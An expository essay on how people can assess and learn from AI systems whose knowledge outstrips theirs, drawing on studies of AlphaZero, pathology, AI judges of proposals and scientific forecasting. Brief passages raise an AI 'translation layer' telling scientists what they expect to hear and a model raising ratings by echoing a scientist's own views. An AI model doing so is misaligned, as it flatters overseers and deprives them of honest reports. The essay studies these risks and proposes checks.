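The best-known attempt to teach experts concepts that only a machine had learned is a chess study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025). AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games. Its neural network suggests promising moves, and a search works through what could follow them.

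Schut and colleagues wanted the ideas behind AlphaZero's plans, so they compared the sequence of moves it preferred with sequences it had considered and rejected. They represent a concept as a list of numbers v that gives a score to AlphaZero's internal state z at each step. They look for the v that

minimises ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected) at every step

If the plan avoids something rather than pursuing it, the inequality is reversed. This is a *convex optimisation* problem, so a solution that no small change can improve is also the best overall.

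Suppose the internal state is (3, 1, 5) in the preferred sequence and (1, 1, 4) in the rejected one, and the preferred score must be at least 1 higher, since a list of zeros would otherwise satisfy every condition. The smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which uses only the number that differs most. In one of the layers that Schut and colleagues searched, the state has 16,384 numbers, and each comparison of two sequences adds a condition for every step. Keeping v small leaves most of its entries at zero, which helps remove irrelevant information.

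To find advanced ideas, the researchers started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61% of the available points against the weaker.

Most of the resulting lists were useless or captured something players already knew. Schut and colleagues first filtered them by testing whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. They used a version that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the concept's positions, trained it on some of these positions with the final version's answers, and tested it on the rest. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games led to much less improvement. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. For the remaining concepts, brief training on examples could bring an earlier version to a level that AlphaZero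 had needed 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of training to reach. Training on a concept's positions also improved play in random positions, so some of the gain was general skill.

The second filter looked for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran human games and AlphaZero's games through the network and extracted the main patterns in its internal states for each set. They then tried to rebuild v from each set of patterns:

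novelty = error using patterns from human games − error using patterns from AlphaZero's games

The researchers kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games rebuilt it better than patterns from grandmasters' games, however many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1%, and fewer than 2% of candidates passed both filters. The novelty score only measures what grandmasters have played, so an idea they know but avoid could also look new.

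### Four grandmasters

For each surviving concept, Schut and colleagues collected *prototypes*, positions in which the concept favours AlphaZero's plan over an alternative. They gave these as puzzles to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, and counted AlphaZero's move as the correct answer. Each player first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

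| Player | Before | After | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The article gives the last change as 6 points, which would fit 7 of 16 rather than 7 of 15. Overall, the players' success rate rose from 25% to 47%.

The players seem to have found the ideas both good and unfamiliar. They called them "clever" and "very interesting", and described some moves as "something new" and "not natural". One idea was "hard to spot" even with the solution in view.

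In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later it gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which is nine points for six by the usual count. The sacrifice works because the advanced pawn has left Black's king exposed. Without that weakness, White would be losing. The grandmaster got none of this concept's four puzzles right before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

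In *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk on the project, Kim (2023) says the grandmasters received no explanations because some popular methods for explaining neural networks had produced nearly the same picture for a trained network as for one with random settings. Showing the grandmasters only AlphaZero's moves avoided such failures, but they had to work out the connections themselves.

### What the players learned

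The study had only four players, which Schut and colleagues acknowledge is very few, and each worked on different concepts. Across the thirteen concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed level on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but with results spread this way, the standard error across concepts can't be below about 0.3. If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about 5% of the time. So the improvement is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the published figures suggest.

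It is harder to tell what caused the improvement. The AI pupils had a control group that trained on random positions, but the article describes none for the grandmasters. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might realise that the natural move is usually wrong in these puzzles and look for strange ones. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that elite players already look for unusual ideas. That is plausible, but the players missed three quarters of the puzzles at first. To test this, a second group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, or the same players could have been tested on concepts they hadn't studied. If they had improved just as much, the particular concepts would explain little of the improvement.

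The scores also don't show whether a player understood the reason for a move. The players' comments help. One grandmaster, for example, explained a queen move by listing the squares it protected and the pawn advance it prepared. A stricter test would change the position so that the reason no longer applies. In the puzzle with the sacrifice, researchers could put Black's pawn back on its original square. A player who understood the idea would keep the queen, while one who had only learned that AlphaZero often sacrifices pieces might still give it up. Schut and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which players try their own moves against AlphaZero to find out why it didn't choose them.

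Kim says the experts failed to learn some of the concepts. But the players' puzzle counts imply that only one player attempted each concept, with about four puzzles to show what they had learned, so a failure is very weak evidence that people can't learn the concept.

Chess games have clear results, so grandmasters who adopted AlphaZero's ideas could find out whether they won more often. The puzzles measured only whether the grandmasters agreed with AlphaZero. AlphaZero is strong enough that its moves are trustworthy on the whole, but the consistency checks on Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on AlphaZero's design, showed that they are not trustworthy in every position.

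When a model answers a scientific question, there is usually no such result to check the answer against. A biologist could learn to predict a protein model's judgments and come to find them convincing while both the biologist and the model are wrong.

### Teachers who organise things as their pupils do

Pupils may fail to learn because of the examples their teacher chooses. Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, tested this with 480 people and simulated machine teachers. Each person saw a grid of either blank squares or cartoon dinosaurs that varied in features such as neck length. The items belonged to hidden categories, which were either the quarters of the grid or its columns. The teacher revealed one labelled example from each category, and the person labelled the rest.

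The teacher chose the example nearest the middle of each category on its own grid. If the pupil's grid matched, that example was surrounded by other members of its category and was a good guide to them. Sucholutsky and colleagues created misaligned teachers by shuffling the teacher's grid. An example from the middle of a category on the teacher's grid could then be at the category's edge on the pupil's grid, where its neighbours belonged to other categories.

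People generally learned more from better-aligned teachers. A teacher with no errors and an alignment of 0.3 produced about the same results as one with a 40% error rate and an alignment of 0.8. But every participant saw correct labels, and the researchers simulated the errors afterwards by changing which labels counted as true. Pupils who saw contradictory labels might notice and stop trusting the teacher. The benefit of alignment was also less clear when the categories were columns, perhaps because people didn't expect that arrangement. The correlation between alignment and accuracy was 0.86 with dinosaurs and 0.59 with blank squares, though the blank-squares figure comes from six teachers and could be due to chance.

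People might fail to learn a concept from a scientific model because the examples were badly chosen, even if the concept is correct and they are capable of understanding it. Pupils' scores are also a poor guide to the teacher's accuracy, because a careless teacher who thinks like the pupil can do as well as a perfect one who doesn't.

### Whether explanations help

A model could also explain its concept in words. Ai and colleagues tried this with a simple strategy for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. The strategy is to choose the test that comes closest to splitting the fault's possible locations in half. With eight possible locations, a test that separates four from four provides 1 bit of information, while one that separates one from seven provides 0.54. A program learned the strategy, and language models turned it into plain English. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 62 received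 these explanations, 42 received short ones written by experts, and 40 learned from feedback alone. All then took tests on circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list.

The three groups showed no reliable difference on any of the tests. AI judges had rated the language models' explanations above older, hand-written templates, even though those templates had taught people successfully in earlier studies. In an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who did well on their first question, the experts' explanations helped with circuits, while the language models' explanations were no better than none. Ai and colleagues suspect that the longer explanations took more effort to understand than the problem took to solve. The study used models from early 2025, and current ones may write better explanations, but a high rating from an AI judge does not replace testing whether people learn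 from them.

The gains can be small even when explanations help. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment in which people learned to predict the output of a standard formula for blood alcohol. Those who saw how a different input would have changed the answer were right 63.6% of the time on new cases, compared with 61.4% for those who read about causes and 59.0% for a control group. Explanations of scientific models can also be faithful to a model's mathematics and still not fit the concepts and scales that scientists reason with, as *Explainable AI* (2026) points out.

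### A feature that pathologists learned

In pathology, people have learned a concept from a medical model and could also check it against patient outcomes. Researchers trained a model to predict survival from microscope images of colorectal tumours, without telling it what to look for. *SARIFA and Lipid Metabolic Reprogramming in Prostate Cancer* describes how they then grouped small patches of the images by their embeddings and examined the group most strongly associated with high predicted risk. These patches showed small clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat, a pattern the researchers named the tumour-adipose feature.

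*Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* reports a test of whether people could recognise the feature in 200 patches. Two pathologists were right 87% and 90.5% of the time. Three non-pathologists scored 90%, 93% and 95.5%, so recognising it evidently took no medical expertise. The test couldn't show whether anyone understood why the feature mattered. But the amount of it in a patient's tumour predicted survival by itself, so the people in the test had learned something true about the disease as well as about the model.

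Other pathologists, working independently of the model, had described tumour cells in direct contact with fat cells and found that this also predicted worse outcomes. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* compares the two features and finds them strikingly similar. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, a meta-analysis, finds that the pathologists' feature does predict worse outcomes, although all the studies it combined looked back at existing records. This independent evidence is much stronger support than the model could have provided alone.

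The feature was also unusually easy to teach because it is visible and pathologists already had words for tumour cells and fat. A concept in a protein embedding may have neither advantage.

### Whether science will need translators

The computational biologist Matthew Carter expects such concepts to become common. His 2026 essay *The Legibility Problem* argues that AI systems may produce scientific knowledge that people can't understand, and that this problem is separate from the problem of seeing inside the models. He compares this to chess. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat both grandmasters and supercomputers, but after AlphaZero a human partner had nothing to add. Players now trust engines whose moves can be "too far past the human frontier" to understand fully.

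Carter thinks AI could change science more than it changed chess, because a scientific theory can replace the concepts of its field, while a chess engine can't change the rules. Germ theory and quantum mechanics did this over generations, and AI systems might do it in months. They might also develop their own conventions by working mainly with each other. Carter worries that discoveries would then go unused, since people have to turn them into medicines, materials and policies. To prevent this without slowing research, he proposes new places to store AI-generated findings, systems that specialise in explaining rather than discovering, and a "translation layer" between human and AI science.

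One of Carter's own examples counts against part of this argument. Millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin, though nobody fully understands how it works. Carter replies that metformin emerged from a long chain of human experiments. But a clinical trial could also test a drug that an AI system proposed for reasons people can't understand. The lack of a theory would matter mainly when people were deciding where else the drug might work or fail, as with the red light that flashed for certain towns.

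Chess and Go also give some reason for optimism. Carter himself observes that top grandmasters are stronger than any earlier generation because they study with engines. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research showing that Go players improved after superhuman programs appeared, partly by abandoning traditional strategies. It adds that game-playing models can now explain their moves in English. AI science can also be legible. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that discovered new facts about yeast genetics. Adam expressed competing hypotheses in logic and chose experiments to decide between them. King wants future systems to combine neural networks with formal reasoning and records of this kind. Such systems would be easier to read, but that might not help much if the best predictions come from the neural part.

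Kim expects that people will be unable to grasp some machine concepts, and would choose carefully which concepts to study. The AlphaZero study can't show how many concepts are beyond human understanding, because Schut and colleagues selected ones that another AI could learn quickly.

New words may help people learn the machine concepts that are within their reach. Kim compares such words to the Korean *jeong*, an attachment somewhere between liking and love that grows slowly and is never romantic. Outsiders need to learn a good deal about Korean culture before they can use the word properly. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing words for machine concepts. The paper's demonstrations gave a language model new words that controlled the length and variety of its responses. People already understood length and variety, so the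 harder task of teaching people a machine's concepts this way remains to be demonstrated.

A translation layer would also need testing because it might learn to tell scientists what they expect to hear, like the human simulator in the diamond story. Researchers could check for this by teaching one group of scientists with the translator's explanation, showing another group only the model's past answers, and asking both to predict the model's answers on new cases where it disagrees with accepted opinion. An explanation that merely repeats accepted opinion would not help the first group predict those answers.

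## People's expectations of agreement against measured agreement

Most people who use an AI system never test whether it agrees with them. They guess, and they decide which tasks to give it based on that guess. Researchers can check such guesses by asking people to predict a model's choices and comparing the predictions with what the model does, as He, Shorrer and Xia did in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2026).

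Their subjects first made a series of economic decisions for themselves, for real stakes. The decisions involved risk, waiting for a reward, sharing with others, and games whose outcome also depends on another player. The subjects then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose in the same situations if told to decide for a human user. They earned a bonus when a prediction came close to the average choice of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Decisions like these have no answer that is correct for everyone, so the experiment measured expectations of agreement rather than accuracy.

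The subjects expected GPT-4o to choose more like people than it did. In every decision, their average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's.

### Projection

All the subjects predicted GPT-4o's average choice, but their predictions correlated strongly with their own choices in the same problem. Those who avoided risk tended to expect the model to avoid it too. If subjects had relied only on what they knew about chatbots, cautious and risk-seeking subjects would have had no particular reason to give different answers. A subject's choices in related problems also predicted the guess, which suggests that people attribute their general tastes to the model and not just a particular answer.

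He and colleagues call this *self-projection*, and they distinguish it from *anthropomorphic projection*, the assumption that a model chooses as people in general do. Their formula combines the two:

expected AI choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × b

Here b is the difference between the AI's real choice and the average human choice. Someone with accurate expectations has ρ = 0 and r = 1. A higher ρ means more self-projection, and a lower r means more anthropomorphic projection.

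Suppose people invest 50 out of 100 on average and the AI invests 80, so b is 30. With ρ = 0.4 and r = 0.3, a woman who would invest 20 expects the AI to invest 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 + 0.3 × 30 = 47. She thinks the AI's investment differs from hers by 27, but the actual difference is 60. A man who would invest 90 expects the AI to invest 75, so he thinks they differ by 15, but the actual difference is 10. A person who resembles the AI can therefore underestimate how closely they agree.

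Another group of subjects predicted other people's choices. They projected themselves onto those people about as much as the earlier subjects had onto the AI, but their predictions were much more accurate. Guessing close to the average human choice works well when the target is human.

In their study, He and colleagues found no evidence that experienced AI users made better predictions, or that they projected themselves much less. Using a chatbot every day may teach people little about predicting its answers, because they rarely write down what they expect before reading them.

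GPT-4o is an old model, and He and colleagues accept that newer ones may come closer to what people expect. They think self-projection will last longer. If two people with different tastes each expect the same model to share theirs, at least one will be wrong, however good the model is.

These mistakes can lead people to delegate when they would do better deciding for themselves. Suppose a user's loss from delegating is the square of the distance between the AI's choice and the one she wants, and her loss from deciding for herself is 10. The AI's choices are 8 away from hers, but she believes they are only 4 away. She expects a loss of 16 from delegating, so she decides for herself. Developers then improve the AI until its choices are 6 away. She believes they are 3 away, expects a loss of 9, delegates, and loses 36. He and colleagues prove that better alignment can leave people worse off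 in this way. They also show that people with unusual tastes may do better than others who project just as much, because they are more likely to notice that the AI isn't like them.

### From a few answers to the rest

People also form expectations from the answers they have seen. This works well with other people, since a student who can do calculus can nearly always do fractions. He and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vafa and others in which participants saw how a person or a language model had done on one task and guessed how they would do on another. Participants guessed well for people and poorly for language models. In another experiment from that year, Dreyfuss and Raux found that people expect the same tasks to be hard for language models as for people. This expectation can mislead them. A student who noticed a wrong unit would probably redo the calculation, but ChatGPT failed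 to do so in Lavinda's test.

A biologist generalises in the same way if she tries a protein model on ten proteins she knows well, finds the answers right and trusts it on an eleventh. She knows the ten proteins because they are famous, and the model probably had plenty of data on their relatives. She could reduce the problem by drawing the test proteins at random from those she wants to study and sending them to a laboratory. She would then rely less on her own sense of which proteins are similar.

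### What scientists think of AI ideas

The subjects in He and colleagues' study knew what they themselves would choose. Scientists often do too, since they have opinions about which ideas in their field are promising even when nobody knows which are true. In the largest survey of these opinions, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), Bao, Wu and colleagues invited the researchers who wrote 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate hypotheses proposed by AI models.

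In all, 6,749 people took part, about five or six for every hundred preprints. After removing careless responses and people who had misunderstood the instructions, Bao and colleagues had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists. Such a low response would be a problem if enthusiasts for AI, or its opponents, were more likely to answer. The respondents didn't differ from the others in any characteristic Bao and colleagues could observe, and their fields closely matched those of the full set of preprints. It is harder to tell from a publication record whether they had stronger feelings about AI.

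The researchers gave 26 language models the puzzle and background from each paper, without the authors' hypotheses, and asked them to propose their own. Each author then rated five of the models' hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and likelihood of being true, and rated how willing they would be to pursue each one.

Scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues measured resemblance as the similarity between the hypotheses' embeddings, which has a maximum of 1. For every 0.1 increase in similarity, scientists rated a hypothesis about 0.34 points more likely to be true on a nine-point scale, 0.23 points more feasible and 0.32 points less novel. They were also about 0.13 points more willing to pursue it.

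This may reflect knowledge rather than vanity, because these authors had already studied the question. If their data supported their own hypothesis, a similar one from an AI is probably more likely to be true, and they were in a good position to know. The survey can't separate that knowledge from a liking for the familiar. Either way, an AI system could raise its ratings by proposing what the scientist already thinks.

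Willingness to pursue an idea is an even less direct measure of quality. Highly cited scientists were less willing than others to pursue the AI hypotheses, although they rated them no less novel, feasible or probable.

Bao and colleagues also had AI models rate the hypotheses, using the same instructions as the scientists. The correlation with the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35, so the models' ratings accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists'. The models gave nearly everything a score somewhat above the middle of the scale, while the scientists scored weak ideas harshly. The models also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own (7.30 to 6.20 for DeepSeek-R1), which the scientists' ratings did not support. These models were from 2025, so later ones may do better.

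Training closed much of the gap. After training, a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, could predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher, more reliably than reviewers agree with one another. AligNet's adjusted models matched the majority better than individual people did. But scientists' ratings favour familiar ideas, so a model trained on them would probably learn that preference too.

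### Close scores, different rankings

A judge can give nearly the same scores as a person and still choose differently. Suppose reviewers give three proposals 3.8, 3.6 and 3.4 out of 5, and an AI judge gives them 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The AI's scores are off by only 0.2 on average, but it ranks the proposals in reverse order. A harsher judge who gave them 1.8, 1.6 and 1.4 would be off by 2 points on each but would fund the same proposal as the reviewers.

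Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Better Ideas*, found a milder version of this with 70 one-page research proposals. Student teams, some with AI help, wrote them on 20 questions about language technology and machine learning. Human reviewers and several AI judges scored every proposal from 1 to 5 on qualities such as novelty and soundness. They also ranked the proposals that addressed the same question, as a funder choosing a single project would need to do. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 came closest to the human scores, but its rankings still differed substantially from the reviewers'.

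GPT-4.1 also gave higher scores to the proposals written with AI help, while the human reviewers scored both groups about the same. The gap was widest for "broad applicability". GPT-4.1 may favor AI-assisted writing. The topics could also have contributed, because teams with and without AI worked on the same question in only one case out of 20, and GPT-4.1 may have rated proposals on some questions higher than the reviewers did.

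An AI judge's instructions can strongly affect how readily it rejects things. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' verdicts on research proposals with those of experts. In its tests, Meta's LLaMA-3.3-70B accepted every proposal that the experts considered sound but rejected only 5% of those they considered unsound. With a more aggressive prompt, it accepted 74% of the sound proposals and rejected 56% of the unsound ones. For a judge that rejects proposals at random, these two figures add up to about 100% however strict it is. LLaMA's added up to 105% with the first prompt and 130% with the second, so it had some ability to tell the proposals apart, though little of it showed with the first prompt.

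### TASTE

The most careful attempt to collect expert judgments for comparison with an AI's comes from AI safety research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten researchers in that field to assess 135 proposals that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had about six minutes to read each proposal and four minutes to discuss it.

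At first, when two researchers compared the same two proposals, they preferred the same one 53% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments that researchers had discussed and felt strongly confident about. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments in which the two scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

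| Whose preferences | Which pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | All, before discussion | 53% |
| Two researchers | Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Test labels and scores from researchers outside the discussion | Final test | 77% |
| Test labels and one researcher who scored both proposals | 50 pairs from the final test | 83% |
| Test labels and Claude Fable 5 | Final test | 60% |
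| Test labels and Claude Fable 5 | 74 pairs written for different questions | 69% |

Fable 5 scored highest of the models tested, and nearly all the others scored within the range that guessing could produce. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the order of the models is uncertain. A model that does better on general tests doesn't necessarily agree more with these researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leaders on general tests but scored near chance on this one.

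Claude had written each proposal in response to a research question. The instructions told judges not to dwell on how well the proposal answered it, but the models did, which caused some of their errors. Fable 5's scores in the table imply that it matched the experts on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models' accuracy on those pairs rose by 17 points.

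Models also failed a simple consistency check. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed the probability that a model assigned to its preference by up to 25 percentage points, even though the order doesn't affect which proposal is better.

### Reading 60% against 77%

Guessing scores 50%, so Fable 5, at 60%, was 10 points above chance, and the researchers, at 77%, were 27 points above. Its margin over chance was therefore a bit more than a third of theirs, which makes the model look worse than the raw scores do.

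The 77% isn't quite the noise ceiling either, because it compares one noisy human judgment with another. We can estimate the ceiling by assuming that every pair has a consensus answer, the one most researchers in the field would give after careful thought, that the test's label and the outside researchers' scores match it equally often, and that their errors are independent. Under those assumptions, 77% agreement means that each matches the consensus about 87% of the time (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77). A model that always gave the consensus answer would then score about 87%, and Fable 5's 60% would mean that it gives the consensus answer on about 64% of the pairs.

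The same calculation shows why the filtering was necessary. Taken at face value, the initial agreement of 53% implies that even a perfect model of the consensus would have scored only about 62% on those judgments. A score of 60% would then have been close to the best possible, and a score of 50% would have provided very little information about the model.

However, filtering limits the test to pairs on which at least one expert felt sure, and a funder mostly needs help with the others. A reader on the web forum LessWrong also pointed out that the researchers in *TASTE* could discuss their judgments and the models couldn't. One of the study's authors conceded that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion.

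The recordings of those discussions show why the experts disagreed. According to Baig and colleagues, 17% of the disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal and 9% because someone didn't know about earlier work, both of which can be fixed by talking. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how widely a technique would work, which only an experiment can settle. In a further 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, so there may be no right answer for a model to match.

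TASTE could also measure expectations by asking researchers, before they see a model's choice, which proposal they think it will prefer. If they project as He and colleagues' subjects did, they would mostly name their own favourite and expect much more agreement than 60%.

### Blind spots that experts share

The noise ceiling accounts for experts' disagreements but not for the mistakes they share. Suppose a group of experts compares 100 pairs of proposals and is right about 80, but they all make the same mistake on the other 20, perhaps because they learned from the same textbook. A model that is right about all 100 pairs would agree with the experts on only 80, while a model that makes exactly their mistakes would agree with them on all 100.

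| | Agreement with the experts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 80% | 100% |
| Second model | 100% | 80% |

The experts agree with each other perfectly, so the noise ceiling is 100% and doesn't reveal the 20 mistakes they share. Filtering for confidence and agreement wouldn't remove these mistakes, because everyone is confident about them. Discussion might even add errors if one person persuades another of a wrong answer, much as confirmation bias made judges more confident in an AI's wrong answers.

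TASTE's ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that these researchers may not represent the field. Even if they did, the field is young and could easily be wrong as a whole about which projects will prove worthwhile.

AI models may share some of these blind spots, since they learn from what experts publish. Scientists are less likely to publish a result when they don't find the effect they expected. Bao and colleagues suspect this is one reason AI models so rarely propose that there is no effect. Only 0.8% of the papers proposed this, and in 91% of those cases none of the models did. A model and a reviewer could agree that a hypothesis is promising only because both have learned mainly from reports of effects that exist.

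Experts' ratings have already misled researchers about AI ideas. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) recounts that experts who compared ideas without knowing their source rated a language model's ideas as more novel than human ones. Si and others then had researchers carry out the ideas, and the AI's advantage disappeared.

Scoring by results avoids this problem. *TasteVal* (2026) gives a model a fixed task and measures how efficiently it reaches an expert's score through its own experiments. But choosing experiments on a set task is a different skill from judging other people's proposals, so a model could do well at one and badly at the other.

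In Kanke's study, six AI models read seven recent papers on language technology and proposed 415 small experiments. Each model forecast the results and ranked its proposals, and then other AI systems attempted all of them. The forecasts were better than a simple base rate. A model's top-ranked experiment matched the auditors' favorite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it did so more often than the first experiment the model had written down. The auditors were also AI models, so this part of the study still measures agreement between judges.

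The forecasts depended on what counted as success. Four of the proposals tested whether a model's own errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Reviewers thought all four results supported the idea, but the three proposals that had required a difference of 5 percentage points passed, while the one that had required 8 failed.

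## Scientific cases later settled by experiment or proof

Some AI answers that nobody can assess at first can be checked later, when a laboratory measures the result or someone proves the theorem. Researchers can then score the original answer without asking for anyone's opinion. The score is fair only if they recorded the answer before the result was available and count failures as well as successes.

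### Blind prediction

In a *blind prediction*, one group commits to an answer before the result is available, and another group obtains the result and scores the answer. Biologists have tested predictions of protein structure this way since 1994 in CASP, a contest held every two years. Laboratories that are about to publish a protein's shape first give the organisers its amino-acid sequence. Contestants submit predicted shapes, and independent assessors compare these with the measured ones.

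The main score uses the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre):

score = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If the four percentages are 60, 80, 90 and 98, the score is 82. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4, and the organisers considered scores above about 90 comparable to a laboratory measurement.

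A German research group had failed for about ten years to work out the structure of one of the proteins, even though they had X-ray measurements of it. AlphaFold 2's prediction gave them a starting shape, and they had the structure within half an hour. They could check the prediction rather than trust it, because a badly wrong shape wouldn't have fitted their measurements.

CASP measures accuracy rather than agreement with people, but it can only include proteins whose shape a laboratory has measured. Some proteins have no stable shape, and a high CASP score is little evidence about those.

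### A drug that reached patients

A more recent case is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose a protein to block and to design a molecule that blocks it. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, describe rentosertib as a first AI-generated drug candidate and report that it is approaching the last stage of clinical testing after a positive phase 2 trial.

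In the trial, published in 2025, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for twelve weeks. The 18 patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average than before, while the 17 on placebo lost 20 millilitres. With groups this small, chance could explain the difference, and the trial was meant mainly to test safety.

Even if the drug works, the trial is weak evidence about the AI's other suggestions. Scientists tested this molecule in cells and animals before giving it to patients, so its success would partly reflect their selection. To estimate how often the AI is right, they would need to know how many of its other proposals failed.

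### When the answer key is wrong

A later check can also reveal mistakes in the answers people trusted. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a blind test that the physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague built from 50 problems that physicists had solved but never published. Each problem would take a leading specialist about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched the human answer on nearly 90% of them.

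Raju's team showed Astra the human solutions to the other problems to find out what had gone wrong. Astra replied that the errors were in the human solutions, and it was right in all but one case. Its score rose to 49 out of 50, so roughly a tenth of the answer key had been wrong. Andreas Karch, one of the physicists responsible, now has Astra check one of his old papers a day, and it finds something to comment on in nearly all of them.

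The re-marking could raise Astra's score but not lower it, because it covered only the problems where Astra and the physicists disagreed. If Astra and a physicist had both dropped the same factor of two, the team would have marked the answer correct and not rechecked it. A fairer audit would also recheck a random sample of the answers that matched.

Other physics tests have had similar problems. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32% on one test of research problems and 47% on the physics questions of another. Sous (2026), in *Is Physics Dead?*, reports that physicists at Yale reviewed and re-graded the leading tests, and found that many of the evaluations were broken and that the best models scored close to the maximum. An evaluator who trusted the original scores would have blamed the models for errors in the tests.

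### Forecasting scientific results

Raju's problems already had answers when the models saw them. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (May 2026), Wu, Lu and colleagues tested whether models can anticipate results that appear after their training data end. They turned 4,760 advances from eight sciences, published between January 2024 and March 2026, into 17,429 questions of four kinds.

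| Question | Lowest score among six models | Highest score | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will this advance happen by a given date? | 45% | 53% | 50% |
| Which of four approaches will make it work? | 43% | 79% | 25% |
| Propose an approach (AI grader, 0 to 10) | 3.3 | 5.0 | – |
| When will it be published? (average error) | 36 months too late | 5 months too late | – |

GPT-5.4 did best at choosing and proposing approaches, but was no better than chance at predicting whether an advance would happen. A scientist impressed by its account of how something might work would therefore have had little reason to trust its opinion on whether it would work. All six models are now old, and newer ones may forecast better.

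The near-chance scores are partly a result of how the questions were made. One question was whether, by December 2025, a method would show that a particular kind of compound strengthens morphine's pain relief in mice without worsening its side effects. GPT-5.4 answered no, on the grounds that such an exact finding was unlikely to appear by then. That reasoning is sensible for most claims this specific, but Wu and colleagues had taken this one from a published paper. They made questions whose answer was "no" by altering real findings, and GPT-5.4 answered yes to the altered version of this one.

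GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on advances from *before* its training data ended, even though it might have read the papers. If the questions measured only foresight, it should have scored much higher on these. When Wu and colleagues let models search the web for material from before the cutoff, the models' forecasts improved, but large gaps remained.

The scores for proposed approaches also mix up agreement and accuracy. Part of each score measured how closely the proposal resembled the method the scientists had used, and GPT-5.4 got only 3.3 out of 10 on that part. Models did better on feasibility, at 4.8 to 6.0. A proposal that would have worked as well as the published method would still lose points for being different, and only a laboratory experiment could establish whether it would have worked.

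### Right results from careless reasoning

An experiment can confirm an AI system's answer without showing how the system reached it. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues studied this in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (April 2026) by running AI agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required inferring an answer from limited evidence, such as identifying the ions dissolved in a small sample of liquid. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B, which newer models have surpassed.

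The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step in the agents' written reasoning, for example as a hypothesis, a test or a change of belief.

| What happened in the written reasoning | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never changed a belief | 71% |
| It obtained a result and carried on without using it | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it | 53% |
| It changed a belief because of evidence against it | 26% |
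| It tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

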